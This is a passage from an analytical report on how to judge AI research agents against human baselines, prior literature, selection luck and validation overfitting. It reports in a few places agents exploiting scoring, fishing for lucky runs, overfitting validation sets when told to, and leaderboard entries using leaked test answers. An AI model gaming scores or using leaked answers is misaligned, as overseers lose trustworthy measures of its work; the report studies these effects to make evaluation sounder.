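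Time is a bigger problem for the comparison. The authors had worked on their questions for months, and the agents had six days. A doctoral student given six days to write a paper on one of these questions might also receive a 2. Kirgis and colleagues set out to learn whether an agent can produce a good conference paper, and comparing months of work with days of work is reasonable for that question. To learn whether the agent is better than a person with the same resources, someone would have to give a few researchers the same six days and have the same authors grade their papers, ideally without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote each one.

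### Why the rankings differ

The difference between the studies' results must come mostly from their questions and baselines, because the agents in the successful studies weren't better. The agents that reached 0.97 on the weak-to-strong problem used Opus 4.6. The agents whose papers the authors rejected used Opus 4.8, a later model from the same company. On the speedrun, Opus 4.8 also became less cost-effective than human work after a few thousand dollars.

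| Study | What the agent could check | What stood for the human side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | An exact score, as often as it liked | Two people tuning old methods for a week | Agents far ahead |
| Speedrun price | A noisy score from runs of under two minutes | The average cost of past improvements | Agents ahead up to about $3,300 |
| InnovationEval | A score from long training runs | One published success | Agents reached 15% and 2% of it |
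| Shadow evaluations | Comments from AI reviewers | Two papers that took months | Both papers rejected |

The agents do worse further down the table, where feedback is slower and vaguer. With a quick, exact score, an agent can make up for poor judgement with many attempts, and 800 hours of work at $22 an hour is a cheap way to make them. Without such a score, it has to decide for itself whether an experiment was a fair test of an idea, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed at this. Agents also seem to cheat less when feedback is slower and vaguer. They exploited the scoring in the weak-to-strong study and fished for lucky runs in InnovationEval, but Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like it, and saw the agents abandon attractive claims that their data didn't support.

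The human baselines also get stronger down the table, for reasons unrelated to the agents. A week of tuning is easier to beat than a published method, and any of these studies would have led to a different conclusion with another study's human baseline. The speedrun runs show this within a single set of results. Opus 4.8 kept pace with the average price of past work up to $3,300, but its final program was behind what people had achieved by July, four months after the agent's starting point.

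How much easy progress was left also matters, because an agent that tries every standard trick will look much better on a neglected problem than on a crowded one. Few people had worked on the weak-to-strong data sets, and the baselines had recovered less than a quarter of a gap that turned out to be almost fully recoverable. The speedrun had already become more than 20 times faster before agents started working on it. METR's two interviewees said that ideas for the speedrun were getting harder to find, but that their own growing experience made up for it.

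How much AI research agents can take over depends on how the work divides between open-ended questions and improving a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that split for frontier AI development. If the work is mostly improving a fixed score, the weak-to-strong and speedrun results are the relevant ones, and agents are already cheap labour for a large part of it.

Some of the disagreement would go away if two designs were tested on the same research problem. InnovationEval is the easiest place to start because its task, starting code and scoring already exist. Five research groups could work on it with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO, and the agents' 15% could then be compared with their results.

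## Was the result already known, or about to be found?

The human baselines in the last section measure what people would achieve if they set to work on a problem. It would take less effort to search the literature, where the answer may already be in print, or to wait for the people already working on the problem to finish. An agent sets no record by finding a result that was already published, however good its search was. If the result was a month from publication, the agent made a real discovery, and the world got it a month earlier.

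### How a known result reaches an agent

The result may have been in the language model's training data. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. A result that first appeared after the cutoff probably didn't come from training, although talks, drafts and code often circulate before a paper does. Cutoffs also change with every new model, so a result that was new to one model may be in the training data of the next. By the time Epoch AI finished InnovationEval, for example, the paper that models were supposed to match was probably in the newest models' training data.

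An agent with internet access can also look up the result during the run. In the NanoGPT runs described earlier, Claude Code picked up the Contra-Muon idea from other people's public submissions. Researchers can prevent this by cutting off access, or they can log every page the agent opens.

Sometimes the result is already in a paper that neither the agent nor anyone working with it has read. In that case the agent found the answer itself, which is evidence that its method works, but the claim that the result is new is still false.

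Problems whose answers have never been published avoid most of these difficulties. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 of them from other physicists, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's answers agreed with the human ones nearly 90% of the time. When the researchers showed Astra the human solutions to the rest, it pointed out errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Astra can't have recalled correct answers that contradict the only written solutions. But these were well-defined calculations, so the test doesn't show that Astra can find new questions or ideas.

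The same article mentions a physicist who said that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original took a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. His example is weaker evidence than Raju's, because theses are usually public and the model may have been recalling part of his.

Real discoveries have no withheld answer to check against, so experts have to search the literature for earlier solutions. If two experts search separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many solutions both missed. Suppose one expert finds earlier solutions for 12 of 100 claimed results, another finds them for 10, and 8 results appear on both lists. The first expert found 80% of the second's results, so the estimated total is about 12 / 0.8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, which leaves about one that both missed. The number missed is likely to be higher,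 because a paper that is hard for one expert to find is usually hard for the other too.

Even carefully kept lists of open problems can contain mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of open research problems, with a companion set of solved ones for testing whether AI can rediscover the answers. After a second review, *OpenFrontiers* removed one problem because the answer was already in the literature and another because the preprint that was supposed to solve it had a fault. It also moved four problems out of the open list because they had been solved in 2026.

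### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public register of the problems Paul Erdős posed. On 31 October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that, in practice, "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. It does not mean that anyone has worked hard on the problem. Some of the problems have defeated generations of mathematicians, while others appeared once in an old paper that few people read.

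A team used Google's Gemini to screen 700 problems that the register listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team addressed 13 of them. Five had solutions that seemed new, and the other eight already had answers in the literature.

It is tempting to divide 13 by 700 and call 1.9% the success rate, but Jiang and colleagues caution against this. The 13 mix two kinds of work that need different baselines:

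| | New solutions | Solutions found in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the 700 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Right denominator | Problems that really were open | Problems that already had a published solution |
| Fair baseline | Mathematicians or a simpler AI method working on the same problems | A person with a search engine and the same hours |

Nobody knows either denominator. If 50 of the 700 problems had published solutions, the system found 16% of them, but if only 10 did, it found 80%.

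The count of five is also provisional, because a later search can turn up an old paper and move a problem from the left column to the right. Problems rarely move the other way, so the share of new solutions in an early announcement will tend to shrink.

The eight answers from the literature still saved mathematicians from working on solved problems. Sawhney and Sellke report similar finds, including partial progress on ten other problems in existing papers and a misprint in the statement of problem 1041. A misprint can make a hard problem trivial or impossible, so an agent that solves the printed version may not have solved the problem Erdős intended.

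Broader tallies have the same problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates AI-assisted claims about open problems, many of them from Erdős's list. It presents the table as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems AI has solved.

### The 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices uses 48 multiplications, which was a record only under a condition that is easy to miss. The standard method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

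But an algorithm with 48 had existed since 1968. Shmuel Winograd noticed that each entry of the product, a row (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) times a column (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄), can be rewritten:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − (a₁a₂ + a₃a₄) − (b₁b₂ + b₃b₄)

The first two products on the right are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32 multiplications. The bracket of a's depends only on the row and the bracket of b's only on the column, so each is computed only four times. That adds 8 + 8 = 16 multiplications, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

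Winograd's identity holds only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives b₂a₂, but the formula needs a₂b₂. These are equal for real or complex numbers, but generally not when the entries are themselves matrices. So Winograd's and Waksman's algorithms can't be applied to blocks, while Strassen's can.

| Algorithm | Multiplications | Which numbers | Works on blocks |
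|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any whose order doesn't matter | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Any whose order doesn't matter and that can be halved | No |
| AlphaTensor (Google DeepMind), 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |

These algorithms are useful for large matrices because they work on blocks, so the saving repeats at every level. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by splitting each into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, five levels deep, takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

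Novikov and colleagues claimed the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years "in this setting". That is right for algorithms that work on blocks of complex numbers, and their paper mentions both Strassen's 49 multiplications and AlphaTensor's 47. But the short version of the claim, that nobody had multiplied 4 × 4 complex matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, is false, because 46 are enough to multiply two such matrices once.

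In the narrower setting, there is little sign that the result was about to appear anyway. The problem is famous, yet the record of 49 multiplications had stood since 1969, and AlphaTensor, which was built to find such algorithms, did no better in ordinary arithmetic. About a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication algorithm that needs no complex numbers, but they derived it from AlphaEvolve's. The 56 years without an improvement don't show whether a different search program with the same budget would have found the result, because few people in that time had comparable computers.

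### Yang–Mills and the rivals already at work

Prior work can also supply most of a result without containing it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists had used the theory for decades to describe the strong nuclear force, among other forces, without a proof that it is mathematically consistent. In the announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the checking. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired a committee of five for the Yang–Mills proof.

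The committee accepted the proof in November but criticised its presentation. Checking the formal proof was easy because a computer does it. It was harder to determine whether the theorem matched the announcement. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also said that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

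In its statement, the committee doesn't name that earlier work or say how much of the proof depends on it. Earlier mathematicians and physicists therefore deserve some of the credit, but we can't tell how much. A list of the published results that the proof uses, and what had to be added to each, would settle this better than a general acknowledgement. Running the same model without those papers would also help, though this is hard when they were in its training data.

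Other people were also close behind. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), reports that Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI tools. According to OpenAI's rough timeline, the company got its result before the two posted their unfinished work online. Before AI, few people tried the problem, because it looked too hard to build a career on.

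How much sooner the result came therefore depends on whether the comparison is with a world without AI or only without OpenAI. The proof might have taken decades without AI, but Sussman and Alpöge might have had it within months without OpenAI, if their approach worked. An announcement that compares an agent with the long human history of a problem uses the first estimate, and a rival company would point to the second.

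The same thing had happened a month earlier with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September and that about 10,000 agents, running at once for 88 hours (up to 880,000 agent-hours), proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two scientists were already working on the problem. The Next Web names Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who published computer-checked preprints on related problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof covers fluids pushed by an outside force, a case mathematicians expect to be much easier than the famous unforced problem. It also reports a dispute over who deserved the credit.

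### The old pace as a baseline

When no rival is known, past progress gives a rough idea of how long a result would have taken. METR collected dates for the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, which has circulated since 2018. Of its 101 entries, 13 were resolved from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. About 95 were open at a time, so each had roughly a 2% chance of being solved in a given year, which implies an average wait of about 50 years.

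That average is too long for the problems agents solve, because these tend to be the easier ones, which people would have solved sooner.

METR used the same idea on whole fields in its August 2026 note. If discoveries arrived at a steady rate before AI could have had much effect, then

excess discoveries = discoveries observed − old rate × time

METR chose January 2026 as the possible turning point and looked for a change of slope. This method counts only net progress. If agents set five records that people would have set a few months later anyway, the slope hardly changes in the long run. The method also includes the effects of uncredited AI use, but it can't separate them from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

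The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities. The table converts METR's counts to a yearly pace by assuming reports keep arriving at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
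| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

At the 2025 rate, cURL would have had about 4 reports by 24 June. It had about 32 more than that, and AI discoveries account for about half of the extra reports. At Microsoft, AI discoveries account for almost none of the increase, so either most AI use there goes uncredited or something else drove the rise.

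Increased spending is an obvious possible explanation for the rise in vulnerabilities found. In April, Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix vulnerabilities. If spending on the search triples and the number of vulnerabilities found also triples, the number found per dollar is unchanged. The slope shows how much more is being found, but showing that the method is better requires comparing it with other methods on the same budget.

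The extra finds may also matter less than the old ones. Among cURL's 2026 reports, 12 of the 15 marked as AI finds were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, reported vulnerabilities across all software rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attacks often come months or years after a flaw is disclosed.

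METR found a likely rise in mathematical discoveries, but it is hard to measure. Combinatorics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv averaged 368 a month in 2025 and reached 743 in July 2026, though the number of papers doesn't show how many discoveries were made. Solutions to Erdős problems also rose in 2026, but METR had to guess each solution's date from the year of the paper cited, which Bloom warns against. Those solutions had also started to increase faster in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, which makes any later speedup harder to attribute to AI.

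Green's list shows how little can be inferred from a sparse record. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, two of its problems were solved and a third was half solved. At the old pace, about 1.1 solutions would be expected in that time, and three or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Without the half-solved problem, the chance of two or more is about 30%.

Sometimes a single event is enough to show that the pace of discovery has changed. METR set aside the seven Millennium Prize Problems as too sparse, since only one had been solved in 26 years. At that pace, the chance of another solution in the three months after METR's note was about 1%. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Picking a list after hearing the news exaggerates the surprise, but METR had named this one in advance.

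The seven optimisation records showed no clear change. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and METR found only one change to it credited to a language model, a 0.6% speed-up. The prize for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia hasn't changed hands since October 2023. The best known exponent for multiplying very large matrices was 2.3755 in 1990 and is 2.3713 now. A real new result can leave a record that seems to measure it unchanged. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications can't improve the matrix record, because applying them repeatedly gives an exponent of 2.79, which is higher than the record.

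Whether progress on the NanoGPT speedrun appears to have accelerated depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September. Comparing progress before and after September would show an acceleration, but comparing it before and after January 2026 does not. METR suggests that contributors may have been using AI without saying so.

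Companies may also keep their best optimisations to themselves. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of its Gemini model's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a process whose improvements made its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. The companies announced these gains, but neither appears in any of METR's seven series. If many more such gains are missing, the flat slopes describe what companies publish rather than what their agents find.

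## How much of the best result is luck and selection?

An agent can have the same budget, setup and prior knowledge as its baseline and still look better than it is, because developers usually report its best result. If luck affects the scores at all, the highest-scoring candidate has probably been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

A circle packing's score is exact, so picking the best of many runs does not inflate it. But if the developer reported only the best run, the method that found the packing may look better than it usually is.

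### The best of 50 equal candidates

Suppose an agent writes 50 question-answering programs that would each get 60% of questions right in the long run, and it scores each one on 100 questions. The standard deviation of such a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so most scores fall between 55% and 65%.

The best of the 50 will be well above that. If the noise follows a bell curve, all n scores lie less than z standard deviations above the true value with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The highest score is then, on average, κₙ standard deviations too high, where

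κₙ = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

and φ is the height of the bell curve. For n = 50, κₙ is 2.25, so the winning program scores about 71%, which is 11 points above its true accuracy.

| Equally good candidates | κₙ | Winner's average score, 100 questions | Winner's average score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71.0% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 75.9% | 65.0% |

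Re-validation means scoring the winner again on fresh questions. Here its expected score falls back to 60%, and the whole gain disappears. The check adds 100 questions to the 5,000 that the search used. A score on 100 questions could still easily reach 65% by chance, so 1,000 would be better. The fresh questions also work only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same questions is selecting again.

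Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula that plant and animal breeders developed for choosing parents from imperfect measurements. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e that of the noise. When the noise is independent, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

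h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If the 50 programs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around 60%, h² is 9 / (9 + 24), or 0.27. The winner scores about 73%, a lead of 13 points. About 3.5 of those points come from its being a better program, and the rest are luck, so re-validation would give about 63.5%.

### Scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

The AIME scaffolds from the start of the report lost more than 10 points between validation and test, a drop that fits the calculation above quite well. In the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, each scaffold could make up to 10 calls per question to GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds, up to 90. Because evaluating one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10, each one answered the 30 validation questions only three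 times.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take about 60 rounds of the 30 questions to get the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so three rounds leave

0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points

The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is. The test questions were probably harder too, since even the majority vote scored about 5 points lower on them. Difficulty and luck together would account for a drop of about 10 points, so luck could explain nearly all of the extra drop. This match is rough because the noise estimate comes from a majority-vote scaffold on the test questions, and other scaffolds may vary more or less.

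When the team re-scored the chosen scaffolds over ten rounds, their validation accuracy fell. Independent sampling had looked like the best search method after three rounds, but after ten there was no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve. Every round used the same 30 questions, so only a test on new questions could show whether a scaffold happens to suit those 30.

### Re-scoring the leaders

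To avoid running ten rounds for every scaffold, Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, in which every scaffold gets a quick score and only the top 20% get a careful one. With 50 scaffolds, the quick stage takes 50 × 90 = 4,500 answers, and ten rounds for each of the ten leaders take another 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half the 15,000 answers needed to run ten rounds for all 50.

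A cascade reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. After ten rounds, the standard deviation is still about 1.2 points, so the best of ten equally good finalists scores nearly 2 points too high. The team therefore also wants a final test on at least 300 answers, with a 95% confidence interval.

Averages can hide how a method usually performs. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic one has the higher average, 20.8%, but does worse than the steady one in 90% of runs. They recommend comparing methods by the probability of improvement, which comes from research on reinforcement learning. For a run of method A that scores a and a run of method B that scores b, let S(a, b) be 1 if a is higher, ½ if they tie and 0 if a is lower. Then

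P(A > B) = average of S(a, b) over pairs of runs

If A scores 40, 44 and 48 and B scores 42, 43 and 47, both average 44, but A wins five of the nine possible pairs, so its probability of improvement over B is 0.56. In the scaffold experiment, ShinkaEvolve's probability of improvement over independent sampling was 0.49, or roughly even odds.

Choosing one scaffold from many needs a comparison with all the others at once. The team's probability of dominance is the chance that one run of scaffold A₁ beats one run of every rival:

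P(A₁ > A₂, …, A_M) = average of S over all combinations of one run per scaffold

S is 1 if A₁ alone has the highest score, 1/k if it ties with k − 1 others for the highest score, and 0 otherwise. With ten scaffolds and ten runs each, there are 10¹⁰ ways to pick one run from each scaffold, so a program estimates the average of S from a random sample of them.

Dominance can favour erratic scaffolds when the field is large. If the steady scaffold above faces ten rivals like the erratic one, it wins 35% of the time and each rival wins 6.5%. If it faces 50, at least one of them almost always scores 100%, so the steady scaffold wins 0.5% of the time and each rival wins 2%. A researcher choosing by dominance would then pick an erratic scaffold. Using dominance only on a cascade's few finalists reduces this problem. Neither probability removes the effect of luck if it is calculated from the same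 few runs that made a scaffold a finalist.

With both a cascade and dominance, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat every scaffold chosen the old way. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. This is good evidence that careful evaluation helps, but little evidence that the search does, since a person can write the majority vote in a few lines of code.

### Agents that keep whatever scores better

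Many agents work in rounds, keeping each change that raises the score and building on it. They check every version on the same questions. Hu and Tang studied loops in which small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured true quality on 600 questions the loops never used.

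The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. Selection is risky when most changes are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the loop's log will show an average gain of 2.6 points.

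In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on unseen questions when it selected instructions using 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. Larger sets always made the scores less inflated, but they produced better instructions only for question classification, not for mathematics. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

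A search can also overfit a validation set that looks large. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to predict how well an AI model would do on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and tried 34 methods of choosing tasks and making the prediction. Its validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00, though one model is a small test. The methods had to work for new models, so the validation set effectively had six examples, not 107.

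### The validation gap in Kaggle-style agents

Agents that enter machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because they see validation scores while they work but the benchmark ranks them on a hidden test set. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) ran several agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions for 24 hours each. The best agent won a medal in about 47% of attempts. For AIDE, an earlier agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising throughout the run, while its actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

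Toledo and colleagues then used the test score to choose which of an agent's programs to submit. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents, it worked as well as using the test score throughout the search. So these agents had usually written a better program than the one they submitted.

The gain of 9 to 13 points is an upper limit on what a better selection rule could recover, because test scores also contain luck. Even if many programs were equally good, picking the one with the best test score would raise the medal rate. The same caution applies to the team's suggestion of submitting the three programs with the best validation scores. That recovered about 10 points, but only because the team counted whichever of the three did best on the test.

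Longer runs widened the gap. In a 90-hour run, one agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell, while its validation scores kept rising.

*AIRA2* (2026), by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, an overlapping team, traced much of this decline to the way agents scored themselves. Each program had split the data in its own way and reported its own score, so a lucky split or a bug could put a poor program in the lead. Some bugs produced a perfect validation score, which no later program could beat. The new system keeps 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. The splits never change, the agents never see the labels in the last two sets, and a separate program does all the scoring.

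| Average position on the competition leaderboard, as a percentile | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

In the text, the team reports slightly smaller gains than these averages imply, 13.0 and 18.4 points. Either way, the agents no longer stagnated after the first day. Choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, so the agents hadn't simply memorised the search data. Most of the benefit must come from scoring every program in the same hidden way. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of fixed splits and outside scoring, which also catches bugs and cheating.

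Large validation sets remove much of the problem. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based agents eight tasks, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and found little overfitting. This agrees with the best-of-50 calculation. At 60% accuracy on 5,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 points, so the best of 50 equally accurate candidates scores only about 1.6 points above its true accuracy.

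Bertran and colleagues also found a simple test for inflated scores. They compressed an agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. Legitimate strategies mostly still worked, because a few words about architecture and training settings were enough to rebuild them. The team then let agents see the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains. The test flagged every inflated checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

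In another version, the agents learned only whether each submission had beaten the current best. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, and sometimes better. With at most 50 submissions, there are few possible sequences of yes-or-no answers, which limits how closely an agent can fit 5,000 examples. This limit weakens as the number of submissions grows, which is why unlimited submissions were such a problem in the weak-to-strong study.

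Sometimes a high test score reflects leaked answers. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), who built the Kaggle-based benchmark *MLE-bench*, mark leaderboard entries whose developers say their agents used leaked test answers. Two of the marked entries are Disarray, the top entry, which won medals in 77.8% of competitions, and LoongFlow, which won medals in 62.7%. The best unmarked entry won medals in 61.3%. The benchmark's list of known problems includes four competitions, out of 75, whose public files give away the answers. Those four could add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, which could account for LoongFlow's lead over the best unmarked entry but not for Disarray's.

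### Giving the baseline as many chances

If an agent gets to keep the best of many noisy scores and the baseline gets one score, the comparison credits the agent with luck. For two methods of equal quality and equal noise, the false credit is

(κ for the agent's number of chances − κ for the baseline's) × standard deviation

In the example with 100 questions, an agent with 50 candidates would seem to be 11 points better than a baseline with one candidate and 3.5 points better than a baseline with ten. If the agent and the baseline each had 50 candidates, this false advantage would average zero.

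Selection also affects comparisons between whole runs. In the autoresearch comparison, TPE's results had a standard deviation of 0.0019 between runs. If one developer reported the best of ten TPE runs and another reported a single run, their scores would differ by about 0.003 on average, even though both used the same program. That difference is as large as the best hybrid's lead over TPE in the published averages.

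Giving both methods the same number of tries doesn't cancel the luck when one method's scores vary more. If an agent's scores vary by 4.9 points and the baseline's by 2, picking the best of 50 on both sides still favours the agent by about 6.5 points. Re-scoring both winners on fresh data is safer, as METR did with the agents' speedrun gains. The number of tries still matters after re-scoring, because a method that gets more candidates has a larger budget.

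Selection can also make the baseline too strong. A researcher who tests nine equally good baselines once each and compares the agent with the highest score has set the baseline about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Published records on noisy benchmarks have the same problem, since each may be the best of several runs, so re-running the baseline is better than copying its number from a paper.

### How many problems did the agent try?

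Developers also choose which problems to announce, so readers need to know how many the agent tried. Five new records are impressive if the agent tried 67 problems, a success rate of 7%, and much less so if it tried 700.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) reports the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The paper also lists the problems where it fell short of the best known construction, so readers can put the successes in context and see that the typical outcome was a tie with existing mathematics.

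The 67 problems aren't a random sample of mathematics. The team describes AlphaEvolve as a tool for building objects that score well on some measure, so the success rate applies to problems of that kind. They found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score doesn't improve smoothly. Some of the results had appeared in the first AlphaEvolve paper, so its list of more than 50 problems isn't independent evidence. Even a known denominator can mix different things, as the count of 700 Erdős problems did. Georgiev and colleagues have published a repository of the problems with code, so someone could run sequential sampling or a solver on all of them and count the failures of those methods too. They acknowledge that experts with traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

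The number of runs per problem also matters, because an announced success says little about the next run if the developer ran the method 20 times to get it. Georgiev and colleagues handled this well in their tests of AlphaEvolve. To measure how parallel computing affects speed, they averaged 100 experiments with two processor threads and fewer with more threads, down to ten with 20 threads. Repeated runs are a good method when the stated cost includes all of them. For one simple problem, the most economical way to beat the published bound was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total.

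### The failures that nobody published

Journals select results too. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers save riskier ideas for Registered Reports, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 52-point gap. Machine learning has a similar pattern. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed articles that apply it to fluid equations and concluded that researchers rarely publish cases where it does worse than the baseline.

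In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that this record misleads AI agents at several steps. A model trained on it learns that most ideas work. When the agent searches for papers, it mostly finds positive ones, because authors mention negative findings less often in titles and abstracts. The model may then leave caveats out of its summary, and an AI reviewer may prefer the more confident proposal. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early studies supported it, but a large multi-lab replication found little effect. An agent that retrieved only the early papers could propose it as a promising direction.

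Chauhan measures the distortion with a null result gap:

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successes − share that hold up

In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses are reported as successes, while about 36% of results replicated in a sample of 100 studies, so the gap, Δ, is about 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan then assumes that retrieval, writing and automated review multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or 2.18 in total. Nobody has measured those multipliers in a working agent. Applying them to a gap of 0.56 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares, so Chauhan treats the result as an index. The steps are plausible, but 2.18 shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

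The effect on agents is still untested. Lee proposes giving language models the starting details of several hundred completed clinical trials and checking whether the models overestimate the chance of success. Lee also cites some evidence that failures are useful training data, from chemists who improved a model's predictions of reactions by including failed ones.

Unpublished failures also affect the comparison with people. Experienced scientists remember what they and their colleagues tried and abandoned, but an agent that relies on published papers doesn't have that knowledge. On a problem with many unpublished dead ends, the agent may spend much of its budget repeating them. A human baseline drawn from people who have worked on the problem would therefore partly measure the value of knowing about those failures. Giving the agent the same people's lab notes would show how much that knowledge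 helps.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

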